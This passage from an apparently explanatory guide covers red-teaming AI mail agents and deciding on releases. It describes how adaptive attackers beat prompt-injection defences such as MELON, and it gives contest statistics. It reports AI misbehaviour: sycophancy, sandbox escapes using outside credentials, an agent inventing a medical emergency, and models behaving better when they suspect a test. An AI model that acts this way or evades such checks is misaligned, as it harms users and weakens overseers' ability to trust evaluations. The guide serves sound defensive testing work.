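At 1.5%, the nightly search finds a new technique about once every 67 successes, or every five days. The search costs about $12,600 a month, or roughly $2,100 per new technique. If only one technique had appeared exactly once in 800 successes, finding the next new one would take about two months and cost about $25,000, and the company might do better to spend the money on human testers.

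The estimate is rough because it rests on only six such techniques, and chance alone could put the true figure anywhere between about 0.5% and 3%. The estimate also depends on how finely the engineer divides the techniques. A fuzzer's successes are not independent, so the engineer should count only one from each family of variants. A low figure doesn't measure severity either, since the one technique still missing could be the most harmful.

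### How an adaptive attacker breaks the estimate

Good-Turing predicts the next success from the same search against the same assistant, but an attacker can adapt and search differently. Someone who sees that fake travel agencies no longer work will stop using them, so the mix of techniques in last month's results does little to predict what that person will try next.

A search for attacks can suddenly start succeeding even when nobody intervenes. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences. One of them, Data Sentinel, has a model read a suspicious text and then checks whether the model can still repeat a secret word. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning did badly against this defence at first. Midway through training, it found a few messages that partly worked and quickly refined them into one that beat the defence. An estimate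 based on the early results would have missed this.

Information about how a defence works also helps an attacker. MELON, another of the 12, runs the assistant a second time with a harmless request and raises an alarm if the tool calls match those from the first run. An automated search without this information got past MELON 76% of the time on one model. With it, the attacker model wrote messages that took effect only in the first run, and the success rate rose to 95%.

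For the mail assistant, the count should start again whenever the company fixes a flaw or changes its search method. The estimate can help the company decide when one search is no longer worth its cost, but it can't show that the assistant is secure.

### What each method finds

| Method | What it finds best | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Static attack set | Known attacks that work again | New attacks |
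| Fuzzer or other search | New wording that works in scenarios somebody has already written | Scenarios and harms that nobody has described |
| The company's own testers | New scenarios, and odd behaviour in the finished product | Rare failures, and techniques they don't know |
| Public contest | A wide range of techniques, and which of them work on many models | Weaknesses peculiar to one company's product |
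| Bug bounty, which pays outsiders for each flaw they report | Flaws in the live product and its connections to other services | Parts that outsiders can't reach or have little incentive to test |

Nasr and colleagues offer a rare comparison of several methods on the same targets. They used AgentDojo, a public set of tasks in which an agent handles mail, travel bookings and work messages. These are some of their results for its standard static attack and for their own search, which had up to 800 queries per scenario:

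| Model and defence | Static attack ASR | Search ASR | Median queries to the first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no added defence | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| GPT-5 Mini, no added defence | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| GPT-5 Mini with the filter PIGuard | 0% | 49% | 82 |
| Meta-SecAlign 70B, trained to resist injection | 5% | 96% | 37 |

GPT-5 Mini would have looked immune if tested only with the static attack. The gap is even wider than the one between old and new attacks on Gemini 2.5. Searching is also cheap, since all 800 queries would cost about $21 at the mail assistant's prices. The medians exclude scenarios where the search failed, so they understate the effort needed for the hardest ones.

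The researchers also held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The contest and the search shared 29 scenarios. The search broke 69% of them, and the participants together broke all of them. Only three people attempted all 29. One broke 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two broke fewer than the search did.

So most of the human advantage came from the number of people taking part. Up to several hundred people tried each scenario, while the search ran only once, without restarts. Nasr and colleagues think repeated runs would have helped it considerably. People also chose how much effort to put into each scenario. One or two testers hired by a company are unlikely to do as well as the whole group.

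The comparison dates from October 2025, and automated attackers have improved since. In 2026, GPT-Red did much better than the typical human attack on similar scenarios. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* suggests that the gap will grow. It tested more than 500 pairs of attacking and target models with jailbreaks that imitate human red-teamers, and attacks succeeded far less often once the target was more capable than the attacker. The researchers infer that people, whose abilities stay much the same, may become ineffective against future models. This extrapolates from models to people, and people can use AI tools too.

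Even a weaker tester may find things a stronger one misses. In the study of network security, ARTEMIS found minor misconfigurations in a device, reported them immediately and moved on, missing a much more serious flaw. The best human testers were more likely to investigate further after a first discovery. But ARTEMIS also found a flaw in an old server that every human missed. The server's page would not load in modern browsers, but the agent didn't need one because it was working from the command line.

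Variety helps automated testers in the same way. In *Large Empirical Case Study*, one heavily optimised agent found five real attacks in three minutes, all of the same type. Three simple agents, running for a minute each, found three attacks of two types. One simple agent found none in three minutes. These numbers are very small, but they are consistent with the earlier evidence for dividing a budget between methods.

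### Prize money and public contests

The largest public contests in attacking AI agents take place on a platform run by Gray Swan, a security company that also tests models for the leading developers.

| Contest | Prizes | Participants | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Red Teaming, March–April 2025 | $171,800 | Almost 2,000 | About 1.8 million | Over 62,000 |
| Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, late 2025 | $40,000 | 464 | About 272,000 | 8,648 |
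| Indirect Prompt Injection Black, October–November 2026 | $300,000 | – | – | – |

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the first contest, in which participants attacked 22 models in 44 scenarios and succeeded against every model. Indirect prompt injections succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct attacks in 5.7%, so a developer who tested only direct attacks would have missed the more effective kind. The organisers then replayed a selection of the best attacks. Most agents failed in nearly all the scenarios within 10 to 100 tries, including agents running models that had not been in the contest.

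The prizes come to about $2.80 per success in the first contest and $4.60 in the second, excluding the cost of building the scenarios and judging the results. In the first contest, AI judges made the initial decisions and government experts handled difficult appeals. Most successes also repeat known ideas. The second contest's prizes come to nearly $1,500 for each of the 27 strategies that Dziemian and colleagues identified.

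About 3% of attempts succeeded in each contest. The second contest used different models and scenarios and usually required the attacker to hide the attack from the user, so the similar rates don't mean that models had failed to improve.

The third contest was Gray Swan's largest yet. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI paid for the prizes. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a model from Reflection, calls the contest a bug bounty because participants attack the same software that developers use to run their agents. Participants can therefore find faults in that software as well as in the model.

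Finding enough good testers is becoming harder. The top performer on Gray Swan's original platform was a Melbourne lawyer who was good at persuading chatbots to break their rules. Attacking an agent may involve setting up a web page or a forum post, which takes more technical skill. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to do this work. A few skilled participants also had a disproportionate effect on the results in late 2025. Four of the five most widely effective templates each came from a single person.

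A small company can benefit from these contests without paying for one. Dziemian and colleagues published their test software, but not most of the attacks, so the mail assistant's developer could run its own attacks in the same scenarios. The organisers also gave each participating developer the successful attacks on its models. A company that rents a model could ask whether its supplier has used such attacks in training.

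A modest bounty is probably the better choice for the finished product. The company pays only for confirmed flaws, and it can limit the programme to test accounts with invented mail. It still has to pay someone to read every report, including the many that will be wrong.

### What automated attacks miss

Long conversations are expensive to test because the model rereads the whole conversation at every turn. If each of 20 turns adds 1,000 tokens, the model reads 210,000 tokens in total. At the prices above, this costs 21 cents, about ten times as much as an ordinary run, although some suppliers charge less for repeated text. Attackers in the late 2025 contest had only one turn.

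Programs can be built to carry out attacks over several turns. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) found that people could break defences with such attacks, and Dreadnode's agent has since used an automated method that builds up to a harmful request step by step. That method needed an average of 9.4 trials per goal, compared with 25.4 for tree search. An assistant that remembers things for weeks is harder to test, because a note planted in March might take effect in May.

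A text-only test suite will miss attacks through images. In some of the contest's scenarios, the agent worked from screenshots and the attacker controlled something on the page, such as an advertisement. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed on 16.2% of attempts in these scenarios and on 8.9% in those with ordinary tools. For Claude Opus 4.5, the rates were 1.1% and 0.6%. Most other models did better with screenshots than with tools, so a developer can't infer one result from the other.

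A search also tests only for the harms on its list. In one contest scenario, a planted message makes a mail assistant mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user misses the deadline, but nothing leaves the mailbox. The mail company's tests check for stolen booking codes, so they would count this run as a successful defence unless the deadline was one of the three facts the summary must include.

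Other failures have no definition until somebody notices them, as happened with GPT-4o's flattery. Chouldechova and colleagues consider manual red-teaming critical for finding new kinds of attack and weakness, but add that their methods for comparing success rates are less suited to work that aims to produce examples of bad behaviour. A tester who explores for a week may have four worrying conversations to report and no success rate, but the company should still take those conversations seriously.

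Some failures don't involve an attacker. In the July incident, Claude Mythos 5 was trying to complete its task, and nobody had planted instructions for it. Järviniemi and colleagues found that it often gave invalid reasons for believing its targets were simulated, and they saw similar results in models from other companies. A fuzzer that writes hostile emails would not find this kind of failure, because the problem is in how the model pursues an ordinary request.

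Testers look for such failures by giving the model a normal task and an opportunity to misbehave. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company, and confirmed no cases of sabotage. For the mail assistant, a tester could have Nora ask it to get a refund from an airline that keeps refusing, then check whether it invents a medical emergency to get the money.

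### When a model recognises the test

UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* explains why testing for misalignment is harder than testing for ability. The tester needs to find out what a model will do when it has the chance, not just what it can do. If the model picks up signs that it is being tested, it may behave better than it would in real use.

Models now often suspect that they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) warned that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In one of the institute's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

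Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity during automated audits to see whether the model acted on the possibility that it was being tested, rather than only considering it. According to a LessWrong post by cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a judge model connected awareness of a test with a specific choice Mythos 5.2 made in 43% of the transcripts. For three other recent Claude models, the figure was between 32% and 36%. The post criticises Anthropic for saying little about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

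A clean result is hard to interpret without knowing whether the assistant behaves differently when it suspects a test. Suppose it completes 1,000 runs without a failure but suspects in 960 of them that it may be in a test. If suspicion doesn't change its behaviour, all 1,000 runs count, and the failure rate is probably below 0.3%. If it always behaves well when suspicious, only the other 40 runs are evidence about real use, and the upper limit rises to about 7%. Another 1,000 runs of the same test would barely help, because the assistant would be suspicious in about 960 of those too.

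The effect probably depends on the kind of failure. If an assistant is suspicious of the planted email because it looks artificial, the same suspicion could protect it from a clumsy attack in real use, but not from a convincing one. For failures without an attacker, such as inventing the medical emergency, the model's belief about whether anyone will suffer may matter much more.

More realistic tests are the best remedy. Souly and colleagues designed a test setting whose transcripts the models couldn't reliably tell apart from real use. The mail company could do something similar by giving the model a mix of test runs and real runs from consenting users and asking it which are which. If the model easily picks out the tests, the invented mailbox needs to be more realistic. A real inbox, for instance, is unlikely to contain only twelve neat messages that all arrived on the same morning.

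The company should also report the assistant's failure rate separately for runs where it showed suspicion and runs where it didn't. The comparison isn't perfect, since a model can be suspicious without writing it down and the two groups of runs may differ in other ways. But if the assistant fails in 1 of 960 runs where it showed suspicion and 3 of the 40 where it didn't, the overall failure rate of 0.4% is far too optimistic.

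## Using the findings to decide on a release

At the end of the two-week freeze, the mail company has success rates for several kinds of attack, completion rates for ordinary tasks, and notes from the six people who attacked the product. Some results will be better than those of the version in use, and others may be worse. The release manager has to decide whether to release the new version, often while colleagues are waiting to announce it. A fair decision is easier if the company agreed before the tests which results would stop a release.

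### A limit for each kind of harm

A single overall score would let a large gain in one area hide a loss in another, so each kind of harm needs its own limit. The mail company might use these:

| Harm | Absolute limit | Largest rise over the version in use | Who may grant an exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private data reaches an attacker | 0.2% of attacks | – | Nobody |
| A planted message spreads to other users | No confirmed case | – | Nobody |
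| The assistant obeys a planted instruction, even if a safeguard blocks the result | 10% of attacks | 1 point | Release manager |
| A summary leaves out a deadline | 6% of deadlines | 1 point | Release manager |
| The assistant fails to complete an ordinary task | 10% of tasks | 2 points | Release manager |

Comparing the new version with the one in use reveals a decline even when the new version is still within the absolute limit. It also shows the downside of refusing a release, since users then keep the old version with all its faults. The team should run its latest attack search on both versions.

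The release manager should record any exception to a release limit in writing, with the limit, the measured result, the reasons for accepting that result, the interim safeguards and the date the exception ends. Without an end date, the exception soon becomes the new limit. The release manager's pay should not depend on the launch date.

### Better against attacks, worse at deadlines

Suppose a round of adversarial training produces checkpoint 9, which resists planted instructions much better than checkpoint 8. But its summaries also leave out more deadlines, perhaps because the model has learned to treat any request in an email as a planted instruction. The team has run each test 2,000 times on each version.

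| Failure | Checkpoint 8, in use | Checkpoint 9 | Is checkpoint 9 within the limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking code reaches the attacker | 0 | 0 | Yes; the true rate is probably below 0.15% |
| Assistant obeys a planted instruction | 240 (12%) | 60 (3%) | Yes |
| Summary leaves out a deadline | 40 (2%) | 90 (4.5%) | No; the rate rose by 2.5 points |
| Assistant fails to complete a request to write to someone | 120 (6%) | 124 (6.2%) | Yes |

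Neither version meets every limit. Checkpoint 8 obeyed only 7% of planted instructions when the company released it, but the search has improved since then and the rate is now above 10%. The rise in missing deadlines is too large to be due to chance, since the true increase is probably between 1.4 and 3.6 percentage points.

Checkpoint 9 obeys the search's best attacks nine percentage points less often, but leaves out deadlines two and a half points more often. The loss seems larger than the gain when measured by the number of people affected. If the assistant has 50,000 users and each receives one deadline a week, checkpoint 9 would leave out about 1,250 more deadlines every week. If monitoring finds 100 planted messages a week, checkpoint 9 would obey only nine fewer of them, even if they all worked as well as the search's best attacks. The restriction on the send tool also already stops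 the thefts.

That calculation could change within an afternoon, because one attacker can write to all 50,000 users. If one did, Checkpoint 9 would obey 4,500 fewer planted instructions. The release manager therefore has good reason to want the new checkpoint's resistance to them, and should look for a way to get it without the missing deadlines.

| Option | Effect | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone | Much better resistance everywhere | About 1,250 more missing deadlines a week |
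| Fewer users | With 5% of users, about 60 more missing deadlines a week | The other 95% keep the weaker model |
| Fewer uses | Checkpoint 9 handles only requests to write to someone | The company has to test and maintain two models |
| Added monitoring | A program lists, below each summary, the unread messages it doesn't mention | Nora may not read the list |
| No release | No additional missing deadlines | The assistant stays above the limit for planted instructions |

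The company already has a small model that reads Nora's request and decides whether to switch on the send tool. The same model can choose the checkpoint. Checkpoint 8 writes the summaries with the send tool off, so a planted instruction can distort a summary but can't send anything. Checkpoint 9 takes over when the tool is on and a successful attack would do the most harm. The record might look like this:

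```
decision:    checkpoint 9 when the send tool is on, 8 for summaries
decided by:  release manager, 2 December
users:       5% for two weeks, then everyone
exception:   checkpoint 8 obeys 12% of planted instructions; limit 10%
grounds:     send tool off; unmentioned messages listed below summary
expires:     2 January, or at the first confirmed attack on a summary
next step:   retrain with more harmless messages containing deadlines
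```

The team has to repeat the tests on this arrangement before anyone uses it, because it differs from the version they froze. If each of the first 2,500 users makes two requests a week for the assistant to write to someone, the trial will cover 10,000 requests in two weeks. A fault that affects one request in 3,000 would then have a 96% chance of occurring at least once, although somebody would still have to notice it.

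### How OpenAI decided to release the GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI had good test results on one side and a vague worry on the other. It had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and expected this one to be fairly subtle. Its account, published a week after the launch, describes what each check found:

| Check | Result | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good | They were not broad or deep enough to catch flattery |
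| Safety evaluations | No failure that stopped the launch | They dealt mainly with direct harm by malicious users |
| Hands-on testing by experienced staff | Some testers felt the behaviour was slightly off | Nobody had asked them to look for flattery; some were more worried about tone and style |
| Trial with a small number of users | The users seemed to like the model | The measurements couldn't show the flattery in enough detail |

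OpenAI had been discussing the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for some time. Its researchers were also studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but had not yet turned this work into launch tests. The company had tests for hallucination and deception but used them mostly to track progress.

OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back the update only because of the testers' impressions. It released the update because the users in the trial had liked it, and later said this was "the wrong call". The account doesn't name the person who decided.

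The trial was also less independent of the training than it looked, because OpenAI judged it with the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users that it had added to the training rewards. If people give a thumbs-up to answers that flatter them, training makes the model more flattering, and the flattery then improves the trial's results. The same problem arises when a tester uses one judge both to guide a fuzzer's search and to confirm its findings.

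OpenAI started to undo the update three days after the rollout began, first with the edit to the system prompt and then by restoring the previous version. Restoring it took about a day because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new faults. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so the fault reached a great many people in a few days.

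OpenAI promised several changes to its launch rules:

- Problems of behaviour, such as hallucination, deception and personality, can block a launch. This holds even if the evidence is an indirect measurement or a tester's impression, and even if the user trial looks good.
- Somebody explicitly approves the model's behaviour before each launch.
- Tests for flattery become part of the launch process.
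- Some updates go first to volunteers who want to give feedback.
- The company announces small updates too, and lists their known limitations.

The most important change is that testers' impressions can now stop a launch. It is hard to say how often this will delay good updates, because OpenAI doesn't report how often testers felt something was slightly off about an update that turned out fine. If they raise concerns about every second update, the company will either delay many good ones or learn to ignore the testers again. It would help if each tester recorded any concerns before seeing the other results and estimated how likely each one was to matter. After a year, the company could check whose concerns had predicted real faults.

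### The evidence that developers publish

Outsiders depend on the documents that developers publish with a model to learn about these decisions. Anthropic's are the most detailed about the choice between releasing and stopping. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, covers one model in two forms. Fable has strict filters for hacking and biology and is open to everyone, while Mythos has looser filters and is directly available only to approved people and organisations.

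The card uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and kept the biological safeguards it had used for Fable 5.

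These thresholds describe what a model can do and determine which safeguards it needs, but they don't set a limit on how often attacks on those safeguards may succeed. For hacking, Anthropic reports that it found no evidence of a critical jailbreak in Fable 5.1. The company gave the filters a wide safety margin, so they block some harmless requests, though fewer than Fable 5's filters did at launch.

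Anthropic also released the model even though its results on the standard safety tests were mixed compared with those of Mythos 5. The incidents in cyber tests had led the company to raise its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", but they did not stop the release.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next version in November, with the same division between the two forms. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), a commentary on the new system card, lists a section on prompt injection in agents in its contents. Help Net Security reported on a different kind of test, in which Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox. Mythos 5.2 used passwords, keys or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5.

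OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also published weaknesses in models they released. GPT-5.6 failed on nearly half of the attacks in its hardest test, and the tree search attack still worked almost every time against Gemini 2.5 in the calendar scenario.

Release documents can go out of date within weeks. Mowshowitz's *AI #192* (2026) notes that Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon two weeks after Gemini 4 Argon, which made his review of Argon's model and safety cards largely outdated. Customers who rent a model should therefore check that the published results are for the version they use.

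### Findings that changed a model or stopped its sale

OpenAI's December 2025 update to the Atlas browser is the clearest published case of a finding that changed a checkpoint. In a more drastic case, two models were taken off the market because of a jailbreak.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company wanted to release the model "both safely and quickly", so it set the filters cautiously. When a filter blocked a question, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, which happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Only a small group of security teams and infrastructure companies received Mythos 5.

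Researchers at Amazon then got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Two days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls in response to their report, and Anthropic suspended both models worldwide. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 19 days later (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*).

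Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new filter. According to Anthropic, it blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Anthropic had built the filter to stop that technique, so this result doesn't show how well it would block a new one. Better evidence comes from tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose researchers, according to Anthropic, described the new safeguards as "extraordinarily strong".

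Anthropic maintained that the jailbreak had not revealed any hacking ability unique to its strongest models. The government evidently took it more seriously, and the two had no agreed scale for rating its severity. Anthropic worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on the draft severity scale only after the suspension began. By September Anthropic had also changed its policy, and Fable 5.1 lets every user look for flaws in source code. Some of the behaviour in the Amazon report may therefore no longer count as a failure.

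This is a good reason to agree in advance how serious a finding has to be before a company withdraws a product. The mail company could ask its supplier what would lead it to withdraw the model, since the assistant would stop working if the model were unavailable for 19 days.

### Why METR doubts that the evidence is strong enough

Anthropic also assesses the overall risk from its models every few months. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) uses eight claims to make its case on misalignment. The company argues that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can hide, and that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour would probably have shown up. It also argues that misalignment limited to certain situations would do little harm on average, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably stop much of the harm. It concludes that the risk of catastrophic harm is low.

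METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed this case in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave much less weight to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

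If a model is safe mainly because it isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, that reason weakens as models become more capable. A low risk rating in July is then little help in deciding whether to release a more capable model in December.

Jurkovic and colleagues also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outside readers may therefore have been too confident.

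In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Its main objection was that the model might have behaved better because it recognised the tests. The alignment assessment had also missed some minor misbehaviour, which suggested that it might have missed more. METR still considered the risk very low, partly because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident, but a company doesn't have that evidence when it decides whether to launch a model.

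The October review had its own limits. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing and METR changed none of its conclusions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) then announced that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. It said that evaluators should own no shares in the company they assess and not depend on it for money.

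For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw extensive private data, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the published report, saying it could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what kind of evidence was missing. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on evidence they can't see, which is still better than having to trust Anthropic alone.

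### What the law and the White House accord require

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them adversarially. Article 55 covers models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that a model has this risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point arithmetic operations. Providers must evaluate these models with up-to-date methods, which includes conducting and documenting adversarial tests. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties have applied since August 2025, and fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

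Article 55 sets no maximum attack success rate, so a provider can meet the duty to test and still release a model with known weaknesses. The duty falls on the model's provider. A mail company doesn't take it on by building an assistant with a rented model, but other laws still apply to the company. If the assistant leaks an EU customer's personal data, for example, the company may have to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours.

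In the United States, the main promises are voluntary. In September 2026 Anthropic and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in December that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the companies have to choose their auditors before the standards are settled.

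An auditor can check whether a company followed its own release rules, but the check is useful only if the rules are specific. "We test thoroughly before release" gives an auditor almost nothing to check. With the mail company's table of limits and signed exceptions, an outsider could find out within a day whether the company had followed its rules.

### Firm gates and judgement

A firm gate stops a release whenever a result crosses a set limit, regardless of the explanation. Its main advantage is that the company makes the rule before it knows which product the rule will delay. By the time the results arrive, many people want the launch to go ahead, and they can nearly always find a reason to discount a bad result. Publishing the gate also lets outsiders see when the company has broken its own rule.

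*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts a related criticism of Anthropic that Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, made in October 2026. Calvin objected that the third version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped its promise to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. He also pointed to a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that the hacking incidents were best explained by a configuration error rather than by misaligned goals, a position the company later withdrew from. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed that it could have handled the letter better. He defended the policy change, saying the company needed flexibility, and listed costly decisions it had made for safety, including delaying Mythos.

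Flexibility has some merit, because a limit can be set in the wrong place. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. A gate that stopped all work at that threshold might have stopped it too early. However, two groups of experts could disagree about whether the models had crossed the threshold, so it was too vague to work as a firm gate. Anthropic had also updated the threshold since its previous risk report, and a company that can revise its own limits can always avoid being stopped by them.

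Gates also cover only the harms that somebody thought to measure. No limit on attack success would have stopped the GPT-4o update, because the fault involved no attacker. The only warning came from people who had used the model and felt uneasy. But people also overruled that warning, so the case is poor evidence that judgement works better than rules. The mail assistant's two checkpoints show a different weakness. If applied strictly, the limits would have blocked both versions, leaving the release manager with no version to release or keep.

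A company can get most of both advantages by making a release easier to stop than to approve. Anyone responsible for the release may stop it on judgement alone, even if the version has passed every test, as OpenAI's new rules allow. Releasing a version that has failed a test requires a written exception with an end date, and no exception is possible for the worst harms. This will delay some good versions. For the mail assistant, a delay costs about $2,000 a day by the earlier estimate, which is modest compared with the damage from leaking thousands of people's mail. Delay does much more harm when a company's current version is under active attack, so the company should have an emergency procedure that lets two named people approve a repair within hours and run the remaining tests afterwards.

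### Rolling back after release

Even a careful decision will sometimes be wrong, so before the launch the company should prepare to reverse it, starting by deciding what would trigger a rollback. After one confirmed theft, all outgoing mail should immediately require approval. If users of the new version correct or cancel twice as many messages as before, the engineer on call should restore the old checkpoint without having to ask permission.

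The quickest fix is rarely complete. For example, OpenAI's edit to its system prompt reduced the flattery but didn't eliminate it. Anthropic's filters work like a permanent partial rollback, since an older model answers only the questions that the new one isn't allowed to answer. The mail company can do something similar by sending every request back to checkpoint 8, which is still running because it writes the summaries.

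This works only if the old version can take over the whole load. Before the release, the company should test and time the switch at a quiet hour with real traffic. It should also check that checkpoint 8 can read anything checkpoint 9 has saved, such as drafts or notes about Nora's preferences. If somebody has rewritten the system prompt for the new model, the company has to restore the old prompt too.

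Rolling back also restores the old version's weaknesses. Checkpoint 8 follows four times as many planted instructions as checkpoint 9, and an attacker who learns of the rollback can exploit this. The company should therefore keep the tighter send permission whichever model is running, and limit the assistant to drafts if it must restore a version with a known serious flaw.

A company can't take back an email that has already reached a stranger. The planted messages also stay in users' mailboxes, where the assistant may read them again, so the company has to find them and either remove them or mark them as unsafe. A developer that publishes its model's weights can't recall copies that others have downloaded, so it needs stricter limits before release than one that can switch its model off.
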